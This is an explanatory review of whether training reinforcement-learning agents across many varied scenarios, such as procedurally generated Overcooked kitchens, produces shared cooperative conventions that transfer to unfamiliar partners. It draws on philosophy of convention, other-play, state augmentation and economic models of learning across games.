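# Do general cooperative norms emerge from training across varied scenarios, and do they transfer to new partners?

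## Conventions, norms and the problem of an unfamiliar partner

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, two or more programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Agents that learn together often cooperate very well with each other and badly with anyone else. One proposed solution is to train agents in many different situations, so that they learn general habits of cooperation that carry over to partners they have never met. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) make this claim most directly in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained agents on a vast range of computer-generated kitchens, with a copy of the same agent as the only partner, and suggested that the variety encourages "general norms" that help with new partners.

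Two cooks walking toward each other in a narrow kitchen can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they collide if one keeps right and the other left. Cooks who have shared the kitchen for a year pass without looking up. When one of them works with a stranger, that year of practice may be worse than useless, because the cook may step confidently to the wrong side. If training across varied scenarios produces cooperative norms that transfer to new partners, a cook who had worked in hundreds of kitchens should do better with the stranger than a cook who had worked in only one, even if the first cook had the same workmate in all of them, and it is not obvious why.

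### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the standard account of habits like keeping right. He started from coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide and more than one combination of actions would suit them. The cooks' problem looks like this, with the first cook's payoff before the second's in each cell:

| | Second cook keeps right | Second cook keeps left |
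|---|---|---|
| First cook keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First cook keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of passing are equilibria, meaning that neither cook could do better by changing course alone. The payoffs favour neither, so each cook has to guess which way the other will step. Here, stepping right makes sense if a cook is more than 50% confident that the other will do the same. Lewis noted that the confidence required depends on the payoffs. If a cook could also wait by the wall for a sure payoff of 0.9, stepping right would make sense only with more than 90% confidence.

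Lewis defines a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. In his first version, everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller definition, which adds two requirements. All this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and there must be another regularity that people would have been willing to follow if everyone else had. The second requirement makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right, for example, is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well.

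Machine-learning researchers mostly keep the regularity and the arbitrariness and drop the beliefs. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, cite Lewis and look for conventions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. They compared how often a played card failed with how often it should have failed if hints carried only their literal meaning. In human games the failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than the literal prediction. For agents whose training taught them to read hints literally, the difference was under 2 points. Reliance on convention is also distinct from skill: the most convention-reliant agents scored 24.2 on average against 18.5 for the human games, with a smaller gap of about 22 points. (The human players come from a community that publishes and teaches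 a system of conventions, so casual players might look different.)

On a strict reading of Lewis, such agents may not be party to a convention, because he held that a speaker who follows a language's rules is party to its conventions only if other people's conformity is one of the speaker's reasons for following them. This matters little for the experiments, which measure whether the agents' behaviour is compatible.

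### Social norms

"Norm" is a more troublesome word than "convention". Critics, including the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, objected that Lewis's definition of convention leaves out what people *ought* to do, even though people who break conventions are often blamed. Lewis had anticipated this objection, arguing that conventions tend to become norms once people see that others expect and want them to conform. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational people could maintain a convention without ever treating it as binding.

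Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, distinguished social norms from conventions by the kind of game people face. Social norms apply in mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict. In her example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. A rule such as "cooperate" is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Her definition does not require the threat of sanctions, though it may matter to some people.

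Unlike a selfish player, people with such preferences rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last. Each player then does best by matching the other, so the norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, even though the problem it solved was "never a coordination problem".

By that standard the two cooks have no norm, since neither gains anything from a collision. Nor do agents that all receive the same reward, such as those in Jha and colleagues' kitchens, so their "general norms" are at most conventions. Bicchieri allows that a traffic convention can become a norm in real life, because reckless driving endangers other people and drivers who break the convention are therefore blamed. But detecting that change requires evidence about expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social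 Norms* (2011) points out that a purely behavioural account could not distinguish a shared rule of fairness from the widespread habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Machine-learning studies mostly record behaviour and scores, and in them "norm" usually means a convention that applies across many situations and that new partners also follow.

### Learning with a copy

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting more or less at random. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, which may be zero. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and one run through the task is called an episode.

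When an agent trains for a two-player game, the simplest choice of second player is a copy of itself. This is called self-play (SP), and it produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. These are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the agent falls into a habit that an opponent could exploit, its copy has a reason to exploit it, so training keeps producing new situations. An unfamiliar opponent's mistakes also do the agent no harm. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a tiny game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. A program that assumes its human opponent will play optimally chooses the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and when the human blunders, the program gets 7. In a common-payoff game, where both players receive the same reward, the same assumption can hurt both players. The program chooses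 the branch that leads to 8 points if the human plays the matching move, but the human plays something else and both get 1, the worst result available.

Cooperative self-play also stops exploring too early. Once both copies of an agent keep right, stepping left causes a collision, so they learn not to try it. Which side they settle on depends on chance early in training. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving. Some training runs would produce robots that swerve left and others robots that swerve right, so robots from different runs would crash half the time.

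Zero-sum games can have several equilibria, so Jha and colleagues go too far when they attribute the success of self-play in these games to a single equilibrium. With two players, though, the equilibria are interchangeable, unlike left and right in the kitchen, because an equilibrium strategy for one side gives the same result against any equilibrium strategy for the other.

### Measuring the cost of a new partner

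Cross-play (XP) tests an agent with a partner from a separate training run. Write S(a, b, m) for the average total reward when agent a takes the first player's place and agent b the second's in scenario m, a scenario being one particular version of the task, such as one kitchen floor plan. Suppose three agents learn the same kitchen separately, each by self-play. With invented numbers, their scores might be:

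| First player | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| B | 60 | 220 | 20 |
| C | 180 | 20 | 180 |

S(A, B, m) is 40 and S(B, A, m) is 60 because the two starting places differ. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define the self-play score as the average of the diagonal, here 200, and the cross-play score as the average of the other scores, here 80. The SP-XP gap is the difference, 120 points. They take a large gap as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

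The gap can be misleading. In the table, A and C work well together but B works well with neither, which the average of 80 hides. Three incompetent agents that score 10 with every partner would have a gap of zero, and Wolski and colleagues discard such agents before making comparisons. Fukushima and Puphal observe that a fall in score with a new partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was. The fall may not show even that, because a new partner can lead an agent into situations it never met in training (a problem of state coverage), lowering the score without any clash of conventions.

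*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) framed cross-play as a problem called zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on a learning method but must train their agents separately, and the agents then play together with no practice. In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. If all the levers look alike, their expected score is only 0.1. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, choosing at random among the other nine yields about 0.11 on average, while both choosing the 0.9 lever yields 0.9 every time. Agents trained by self-play scored the full 1 point with their own copies but failed with each other, which shows that the best policy for playing with a copy can be a terrible one for playing with a stranger. Other-play trains an agent with a partner for whom the interchangeable labels have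 been shuffled, and its agents settled on the 0.9 lever.

Researchers rarely have several independent designers, so they usually run one program several times from different random starting points, or seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked this shortcut for the other-play method in the game Yokai, using 11 versions of the code with eight runs each. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so the shortcut seems sound there, though they tried only one game and one method.

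Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of cooperating with any partner without prior practice together, including people and agents trained by other methods. Hu and colleagues add that work on it typically lets an agent learn about its teammates as they interact. Jha and colleagues use "zero-shot coordination" sometimes for this wider problem and sometimes for the strict one, which is easier in an important respect because both agents come from the same training method.

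### Overcooked

Most of the evidence about varied training comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a small grid of floor, counters and equipment. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so 200 points means ten soups. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The experiments ran for 400 steps on five layouts:

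| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keeping out of each other's way in a small shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what its side of the kitchen makes quick |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners of a loop without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Working out a joint plan, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
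| Counter Circuit | Noticing that it pays to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

Cramped Room is the layout most like the example of two cooks trying to pass each other. In other layouts, a failure may have little to do with arbitrary choices. In one example on Asymmetric Advantages, the human stands near the dishes and a cooked soup, while the program faces a pot that still needs onions. The layout makes the human quicker at filling pots and the program quicker at serving, so the best plan is for the human to turn back for an onion. However, the human is evidently going for a plate. A program that expects the human to follow the best plan also goes for a plate, and nobody fills the pot. Misjudging a partner's competence is a different fault from following a conflicting convention, but both result in fewer soups being served.

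Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse when paired with a model that imitated recorded human play. The agents showed a weaker version of the same pattern when paired with real people.

### Varying the partner

The usual remedy is partner diversity, which means training the agent with many kinds of partner. Fictitious co-play (FCP) is a popular example. Researchers first train a pool of self-play agents from different seeds and save copies of each at early, middle and late stages of learning. They then train one new agent with partners from this pool. The partners follow different conventions because they come from different seeds, and the early copies are less skilled. An agent that kept to one convention would score badly with much of the pool, so training favours agents that respond to what their partner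 is doing. In the notation above, FCP looks for an agent c that maximises the average of S(p, c, m) over all partners p in the pool, with the scenario m fixed.

Because m is fixed, each new kitchen needs a new pool of partners, which takes a lot of compute to train. Jha and colleagues set out to remove this weakness with cross-environment cooperation (CEC), which keeps the partner fixed and changes the scenario every episode. CEC maximises the average of S(c, c, m) over many scenarios m. They report that it improved play with unfamiliar partners as well as in unfamiliar kitchens.

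### General and shared conventions

Whether this amounts to learning a norm depends on whether the convention is general, meaning the agent applies it across many scenarios, and whether it is shared, meaning independently trained or newly met partners follow it too. A convention can have either property without the other. A cook who keeps left in every kitchen has a general convention, but will collide with a cook who always keeps right. Two strangers may both know to pass onions over the counter in Counter Circuit but have no habit in common anywhere else, so their convention is shared but not general.

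The scores only partly separate the questions. If scenario n was kept out of training, a high S(a, a, n) shows that agent a can handle a new scenario, but only with a copy of itself. A high S(a, b, m) in a familiar kitchen m shows that a and b are compatible there. The claim about norms requires S(a, b, n) to be high because the agents have learned general cooperative norms.

Lewis described how experience of one problem can guide people in the next, and where that guidance can fail. Suppose a telephone call drops and the person who placed it rings back. Later, another call between the same two people drops, but this time the other person placed it. Following precedent could mean that the same person rings back again or that the original caller does. A longer history of dropped calls, placed by different people, resolves the ambiguity if the original caller rang back each time. Lewis argued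 that people can rely on precedents because they mostly notice the same analogies and ignore countless artificial ones. Two agents that learn separately from the same varied kitchens are not guaranteed to notice the same analogies, so they could learn different rules that each fit every kitchen they trained in.

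## Why varied scenarios might produce shared conventions, and why they might not

Cross-environment cooperation looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_m[S(π, π, m)],

where E_m means the average over the scenarios m that the generator produces. The same π fills both players' places. If two training runs produce policies π₁ and π₂, their score as a pair is E_m[S(π₁, π₂, m)], and nothing in training ever computes that number. So when two policies do equally well with their own copies, training has no reason to favour the one that would do better with a stranger. Any skill with new partners must be a side effect.

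A change to training that adds no new partners can still greatly improve play with unfamiliar ones. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents averaged 24.0 with their training partners but 2.5 in cross-play, when paired with agents from separate training runs. Training the agents to also predict whether a card was playable raised the cross-play average to 17.7. Hu and colleagues think this pushed all the agents to act on solid information about the cards, and agents that do this presumably have less use for private codes.

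### Why separate runs might agree

An agent that trains in one kitchen can succeed by memorising a route. Jha and colleagues give the example "move to the third cell from the left and interact", which fails if the pot is somewhere else. Their generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens and their agents trained for 3 billion steps, so even an agent that saw a new kitchen at every step would have met fewer than one in 38 million of them. A memorised route is then nearly useless, and the agent needs a rule based on what is in the kitchen, such as "take an onion to the nearest pot that still needs one".

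The argument also depends on separate training runs finding the same rule, which Jha and colleagues discuss less. This is plausible if only a few rules work in every scenario and learning tends to find the simple ones. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents offer some support. Among those trained with other-play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with more complicated networks developed a wider range of strategies. But agents with equally simple networks trained by plain self-play did not settle on the same strategies at all. Simplicity seems to have helped only after other-play had dealt with the most arbitrary choices.

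Variety could also help with new partners without producing any shared rule. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, and the animal determines which. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Bobs trained by self-play still failed with new Alices, because they had only learned about their own Alice's favourite buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone. Varied kitchens might work in the same way, by exposing an agent to so many situations that a stranger's habits no longer lead to unfamiliar ones. Scores with new partners would then look like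 evidence of a shared norm, when they actually reflected better state coverage.

### Two goals, one agent at each

Suppose two agents stand on a grid with two goals. They earn a reward only if they go to different goals, and they lose a little reward with each step. If both goals are equally far from both agents, two assignments are equally good: the first agent takes the upper goal and the second takes the lower, or the reverse. Each agent trained only on this layout settles on one assignment by chance, so agents from separate runs succeed together with probability 1/2.

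In most random layouts, one assignment takes less walking than the other. Because steps are costly, training favours the shorter one, and every run can learn the rule "take the nearest goal". (Strictly, the rule is "choose the assignment with the shorter total walk", since both agents may be nearest to the same goal.) It leaves the choice open only when the two assignments are equally long. Let q be the fraction of layouts with such a tie. There, each run still has to make an arbitrary choice, and the choices of two runs clash half the time. The probability that agents from separate runs succeed together is therefore

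(1 − q) + q × 1/2 = 1 − q/2.

With q = 0.1 this is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the agents that learned one fixed assignment.

Without a penalty for walking, "take the farthest goal" would do just as well as "take the nearest", and two partners that had learned opposite rules would head for the same goal in every layout without a tie. The payoffs therefore determine which rule agents learn, while variety supplies layouts in which one assignment has a higher payoff than the other.

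The example also implies that agents with varied training should do no better than before on the tied layout. But the fixed layout in Jha and colleagues' Dual Destination game is such a tie, and their agents did much better than chance there with new partners, so the example leaves something out. Perhaps agents that can see each other move can correct a clash after the first step, or perhaps separate runs break ties the same way because they share the same code and grid coordinates.

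### Two goals, one meeting place

Suppose the agents have to meet at the same goal before time runs out, and there is no penalty for taking steps. "Go to the northern goal" works in every layout, provided the goals are never equally far north. So does "go to the goal nearest the first player", provided the goals are never equally far from that player. An agent that follows either rule has a general convention and will score perfectly with a copy of itself, including in layouts kept out of training.

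Suppose one agent goes to the northern goal and the other goes to the goal nearest the first player. They meet only when these are the same goal, which happens half the time if the positions are random. If each training run is equally likely to produce either rule, agents from separate runs succeed together with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the two possible rules are instead "northern" and "southern", which never agree, the probability is 1/2. Training on more layouts doesn't change either probability.

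Restoring the penalty for walking would remove much of the problem, because a rule such as "go to the goal that both of us can reach soonest" would then earn more reward than its rivals. How much varied training helps should therefore depend on how often several good rules earn the same reward. There are signs of this in the experiments. Adding a second pair of valid goals to the Dual Destination game more than halved the scores of Jha and colleagues' agents with new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a foraging game where both agents must reach the same goal, CEC agents coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners.

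### Mirror images

Some ties will survive any amount of variety. Let φ stand for swapping left and right, so that φm is kitchen m in a mirror and φπ is the policy that does in φm the mirror image of what π does in m. If π keeps right, φπ keeps left. Reflecting the kitchen and both cooks together cannot change the score, so S(φπ, φπ, φm) = S(π, π, m). Suppose also that the generator is exactly as likely to produce a kitchen as its mirror image. Then

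J(φπ) = E_m[S(φπ, φπ, m)] = E_m[S(φπ, φπ, φm)] = E_m[S(π, π, m)] = J(π).

The second step holds because m and φm are equally likely, and the third because reflecting the policies and m together leaves the score unchanged. A policy and its mirror image therefore get the same score in training, and adding more scenarios keeps their scores equal if the additions are also symmetric. But when a cook who keeps right meets one who keeps left, their expected score is E_m[S(π, φπ, m)], which could be very low.

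Many useful rules, such as "take the nearest goal", are their own mirror images, so the argument does not apply to them. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents learned a general norm of avoiding collisions. The argument applies to that norm if the agents step to the right, which becomes stepping to the left in a mirror, but not if they give way to a cook who is carrying soup. It also applies to going round a kitchen clockwise, because the mirror image is going anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained across many kitchens still split into clockwise and anticlockwise groups in Coordination Ring.

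A lopsided generator could break the tie. If most kitchens had more room on the right, keeping right might score slightly higher on average, which could lead separate runs to converge on it. Jha and colleagues' generator also rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees, but this does not penalise arbitrary rules. Both agents see the same rotated kitchen and still agree on which way is north, so "go to the northern goal" works as well as it does without rotation.

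### Changing the labels for one partner only

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, does penalise such rules, because it changes the labels for one partner and not the other. Its objective is

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))].

Here J is the expected score in a single task, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling chosen at random from the task's known symmetries. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the same environment at the start of every episode. Cross-environment training changes the kitchen for both cooks at once, while other-play keeps the same kitchen but relabels it separately for each cook, so one cook's "right" may be the other's "left".

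A cook who always keeps right scores 1 in self-play, where the partner is a copy. Under other-play, the partner's left and right are swapped half the time, so keeping right scores only 1/2, and waiting by the wall, which always scores 0.9, becomes the better choice. Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's other-play score equals the expected score of two players who each pick a relabelled version of it independently and at random. Other-play therefore trains directly for one kind of cross-play, while cross-environment cooperation can encourage it only indirectly and may not produce it.

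Training with diverse partners would not necessarily lead to the same choice as other-play. In the lever game, a pool of self-play agents would include some that choose each of the nine 1-point levers and none that choose the 0.9-point lever. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that the best response to that pool is to choose among the 1-point levers at random, whereas other-play chooses the 0.9-point lever.

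In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the card colours, which are interchangeable. Average cross-play scores rose from 2.5 to 15.3, or from 17.7 to 22.1 for agents that also did the card-prediction exercise. Self-play scores barely changed. In a small test with people, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

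One limitation is that the researchers have to tell the program what the symmetries are. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but a messier task might have symmetries that nobody has listed. Private codes can also survive the shuffling if they don't depend on which label is used. For example, one of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

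A deeper problem is that other-play's own objective can have ties. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two rounds and two levers. Two agents each pull a lever, gaining 1 point if they match and losing 1 if they don't, and each sees what the other did before the second round. With no shared labels, all they can do in the first round is guess. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they fail to match, they guess again. The expected total scores are:

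| | Second agent repeats after a match | Second agent switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| First agent repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| First agent switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This has the same structure as the problem of the two cooks. Shuffling the labels cannot help, because "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing whatever the levers are called. In the experiments, other-play learned each policy about equally well, and agents from different runs were often incompatible. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, and not just imperfect training, may explain why other-play alone left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

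Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best possible method for designers who cannot share labels, but their proof relied on the unstated assumption that only one policy maximises the objective. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal if everyone also uses the same rule for breaking ties between policies. Their version trains several policies, scores each with a randomly initialised network that all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. It came close to the best possible cross-play scores in two small games.

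They were still unhappy with this solution, because agreeing on an arbitrary tie-breaker is very much like agreeing on which side to keep. They find a natural bias more acceptable, such as a shared preference for simplicity, which would favour "repeat" over "switch". The case for varied training also relies on such a bias, which may not always be available. In another of their games, other-play's best policies have one particular agent change levers after a failed first round, and the choice of agent looks arbitrary. Having both agents guess again would be more sensible, but other-play never learns this because it scores slightly lower.

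Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test in which designers may share high-level ideas but not code, random seeds or settings. Wolski and colleagues' finding about different versions of the other-play code is reassuring here, although every version used the same basic learning algorithm.

### What economists have proved about learning across games

Economists have asked a similar question about people, who rarely face exactly the same situation twice. Steiner and Stewart (2008), in *Contagion through learning*, study a family of games in which two players decide whether to invest. The payoffs depend on a number θ, which is different each time they play:

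| | Second player invests | Second player does not |
|---|---|---|
| First player invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| First player does not | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, investing is the better choice if θ is above 1 and the worse choice if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player does best by matching the other. Players who repeatedly play a single game from this middle range could settle on either action, depending on how they started.

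In the model, players never repeat a game. They estimate what each action would earn by averaging its payoffs in past games, giving weight to games with a similar θ, and choose the action with the higher estimate. Players soon learn to invest when θ is above 1. Then a game with θ = 0.99 comes along. In about half of the similar past games θ was above 1 and the other player invested, so investing looks attractive here too. Once players have learned to invest at 0.99, the same thing happens at 0.98, and investment keeps spreading downwards. Refusing to invest spreads upwards from below 0 in the same way. The two meet where the estimated payoff from investing is zero:

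1/2 × θ + 1/2 × (θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.5.

Steiner and Stewart prove that, in a broad class of games with two actions, players' behaviour almost surely settles on a single threshold as they give weight only to more and more similar games. The threshold doesn't depend on what they did at the start, so two groups that had never met would arrive at the same one. This is about as close as theory comes to showing that varied experience produces shared conventions. The proof assumes that games vary continuously and that they include extremes at which each action is best whatever anyone else does. It also assumes that all players measure similarity in the same way, and that they learn how the action they rejected would have turned out (or can work it out from what the other player did).

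The process depends on the assumption about extremes. In a perfectly symmetrical kitchen, whether keeping right is best always depends on what the other cook does, so the process cannot start. If some kitchens strongly favoured the right and others strongly favoured the left, then under the model cooks would probably learn something like "keep to the roomier side". Like "take the nearest goal", that rule stays the same when the kitchen is mirrored, and it leaves only a few ties.

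A shared measure of similarity matters just as much. In the investment game, the threshold equals the weight that players give to past games with a lower θ than the current one. A group that splits its weight evenly will have a threshold of 0.5, but a group that puts 30% of the weight on lower games will have a threshold of 0.3. If a member of one group meets a member of the other in a game with θ = 0.4, one will invest and the other won't. This example illustrates Lewis's worry about analogies. What a neural network treats as similar depends on its training, so separate training runs could produce different measures of similarity.

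People's judgements of similarity can change too. Argenziano and Gilboa (2024) discuss attempted revolutions in the Soviet bloc. Attempts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed. Poland's was the first after glasnost, the Soviet policy of openness, which changed which earlier attempts people saw as relevant.

Even a shared convention may not be a good one. At θ = 0.4, two players who both invested would get 0.4 each, but players with a threshold of 0.5 stay out and get nothing. Games like this, in which players do best if both cooperate but cooperating is risky because the other might not, are often called stag hunts. Economists have also studied them in the laboratory.

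*Learning Across Games* (Mengel, 2008) reached a less encouraging result with a model in which players learn which games to treat as the same. Two players repeatedly face a game drawn at random from a fixed set. They learn by trial and error both how to group the games and how to act, with a small penalty for each extra category. In one example, three games have the same two actions. Both players want to match in the first game, and both want to differ in the second. In the third, one wants to match while the other wants to differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose each action with equal probability.

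If neither of the first two games makes up half or more of the total, the only stable outcome is for both players to treat all three as the same and choose at random every time. Against someone who chooses at random, both actions are equally good in every game, so telling the games apart isn't worth even a tiny effort. In the matching game, players now average 1.5 points each, whereas they would have learned a convention that earned them 2 each if they had faced only that game.

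Mengel also gives an example where experience of a second game improves the outcome. When players learn the first game alone, it has two stable conventions, one that gives each player 2 points and another that gives them 8 and 6. If the first game makes up more than about 54% of the games played, only the better convention survives, and the players tell the two games apart. The published version, *Learning across games* (2012), keeps the general conclusion that learning across games can undermine conventions that are stable in a single game, however little effort it takes to tell games apart.

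Mengel's bad outcome requires a game in which the players want different things. None of Jha and colleagues' kitchens is such a game, so Mengel's result is a better guide to varied training in social dilemmas than in Overcooked.

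## Tests that separate a shared norm from task-specific skill

Suppose two agents that trained separately in many kitchens score highly together in a kitchen neither has seen. A shared norm would explain the score, but it is only one of several candidates:

- Both agents follow the same convention, such as going round clockwise, and apply it in many kinds of kitchen.
- Both agents are competent in so many situations that it hardly matters what the partner does.
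- The training method leads every run to the same trick, so the agents suit each other and nobody else.
- At least one agent works out the partner's habits during the episode and adjusts to them.
- One agent makes most of the soup while the other keeps out of the way.

Wide competence is the most serious rival in Overcooked, because there is direct evidence that it explains much of what looks like successful coordination.

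### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues trace the gap between self-play and cross-play performance to agents that never learned the task properly, to poor state coverage, or to a clash between conventions. They call only the clash a "true coordination challenge". Their Button Game, in which Bob has to guess which animal Alice saw, shows how easily poor coverage can be mistaken for a clash.

Alice's buttons are numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. With three buttons there are six bulbs, and even numbers always mean a cat. A correct guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. If one Alice habitually presses button 0 for cats and button 2 for dogs, her Bob repeatedly sees bulbs 0 and 5 and learns how to respond to them. A new Alice who always presses button 1 lights bulbs 2 and 3, which this Bob has learned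 almost nothing about. If he guesses at random, he averages 0 points instead of 10.

Gessler and colleagues separately trained ten pairs of agents, each made up of an Alice and a Bob. The Alices cannot have been using codes that Bob had to share, because a Bob trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random understood them all. Yet the cross-play scores looked like those of ten clashing conventions.

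This is a problem for any definition of convention that relies on scores alone. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that earn high returns together, and finds these sets in the cross-play scores of its training population. By that definition, the ten pairs would follow different conventions, even though anyone who can tell odd from even needs no convention.

### Practising from other agents' positions

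Gessler and colleagues saw something similar when they played with published Overcooked agents in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. Some agents stopped making progress when the human left plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, although they still had every skill needed to make soup.

To find out how much of the SP-XP gap comes from unfamiliar positions, Gessler and colleagues devised a training procedure called state augmentation:

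1. Create ten agents from different random seeds.
2. Let the agents play some episodes in every pairing, without learning from them, and save every tenth state. A state records where the cooks are, what they are holding and what is in the pots and on the counters.
3. Train each agent with a copy of itself, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Empty the store, collect new states from the improved agents and train again, for ten rounds in all.

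The agents train for the same total number of steps as ordinary self-play agents. Two different policies meet only in step 2, when neither is learning. Suppose agent A goes clockwise, agent B goes anticlockwise, and they get stuck face to face. That position goes into the store, and A then practises escaping from it with a copy of itself, and B does the same. Each becomes better at handling the position, but neither is rewarded for matching the other's direction.

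Here are the average scores before and after, with gaps as published:

| Layout | Ordinary SP | Ordinary XP | Gap | Augmented SP | Augmented XP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
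| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because of poor state coverage. Their result on the Forced Coordination layout strongly supports this, since 87% of the gap disappeared. The agents in this experiment also had no memory, so they could not have been learning about their partner over the episode.

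Their claim that augmentation nearly closes the gap in every layout is too strong, because 60% of the gap remained in Coordination Ring. That figure understates the improvement, since cross-play scores more than doubled while some agents also got better at playing with their copies. But the remaining gap could still reflect a real clash between conventions, and Zhang and colleagues found clockwise and anticlockwise groups in this layout.

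State augmentation may also lead the agents to share a convention, besides widening coverage. All ten practise from the same store of positions, including some from games with their future test partners. If most of those positions showed cooks already moving clockwise, all ten agents might learn to go clockwise too. The scores cannot separate this effect from better coverage.

### Kitchens where coverage is not enough

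Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, a version of the game in which cooks need information from each other. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction. There are two possible recipes, and a sign that shows the current one is visible only from nearby. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one costs 20, so a cook who ignores the partner and guesses will average nothing. The six new layouts are of three kinds, each with a simpler and a harder version:

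- In Grounded Coordination, one cook can see the sign and the other has to prepare the dish. The cook who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it, at a small cost in points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks receive a signal when a delivery is correct. A cook who misreads the partner's signals can find out and change the interpretation, so strangers can settle on a code during the game.
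- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor a delivery signal. One cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredient that the other puts in the pot.

Ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own copies. With new partners, the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tried gave these average scores:

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
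|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

State augmentation made a large difference only in Demo Cook Simple, where it cut the gap from 138 to 54. In both test-time layouts, agents trained with state augmentation or other-play delivered more wrong dishes than right ones when paired with new partners. Agents trained with fictitious co-play averaged above zero with new partners, but they scored poorly even with copies of themselves, averaging 22 to 95.

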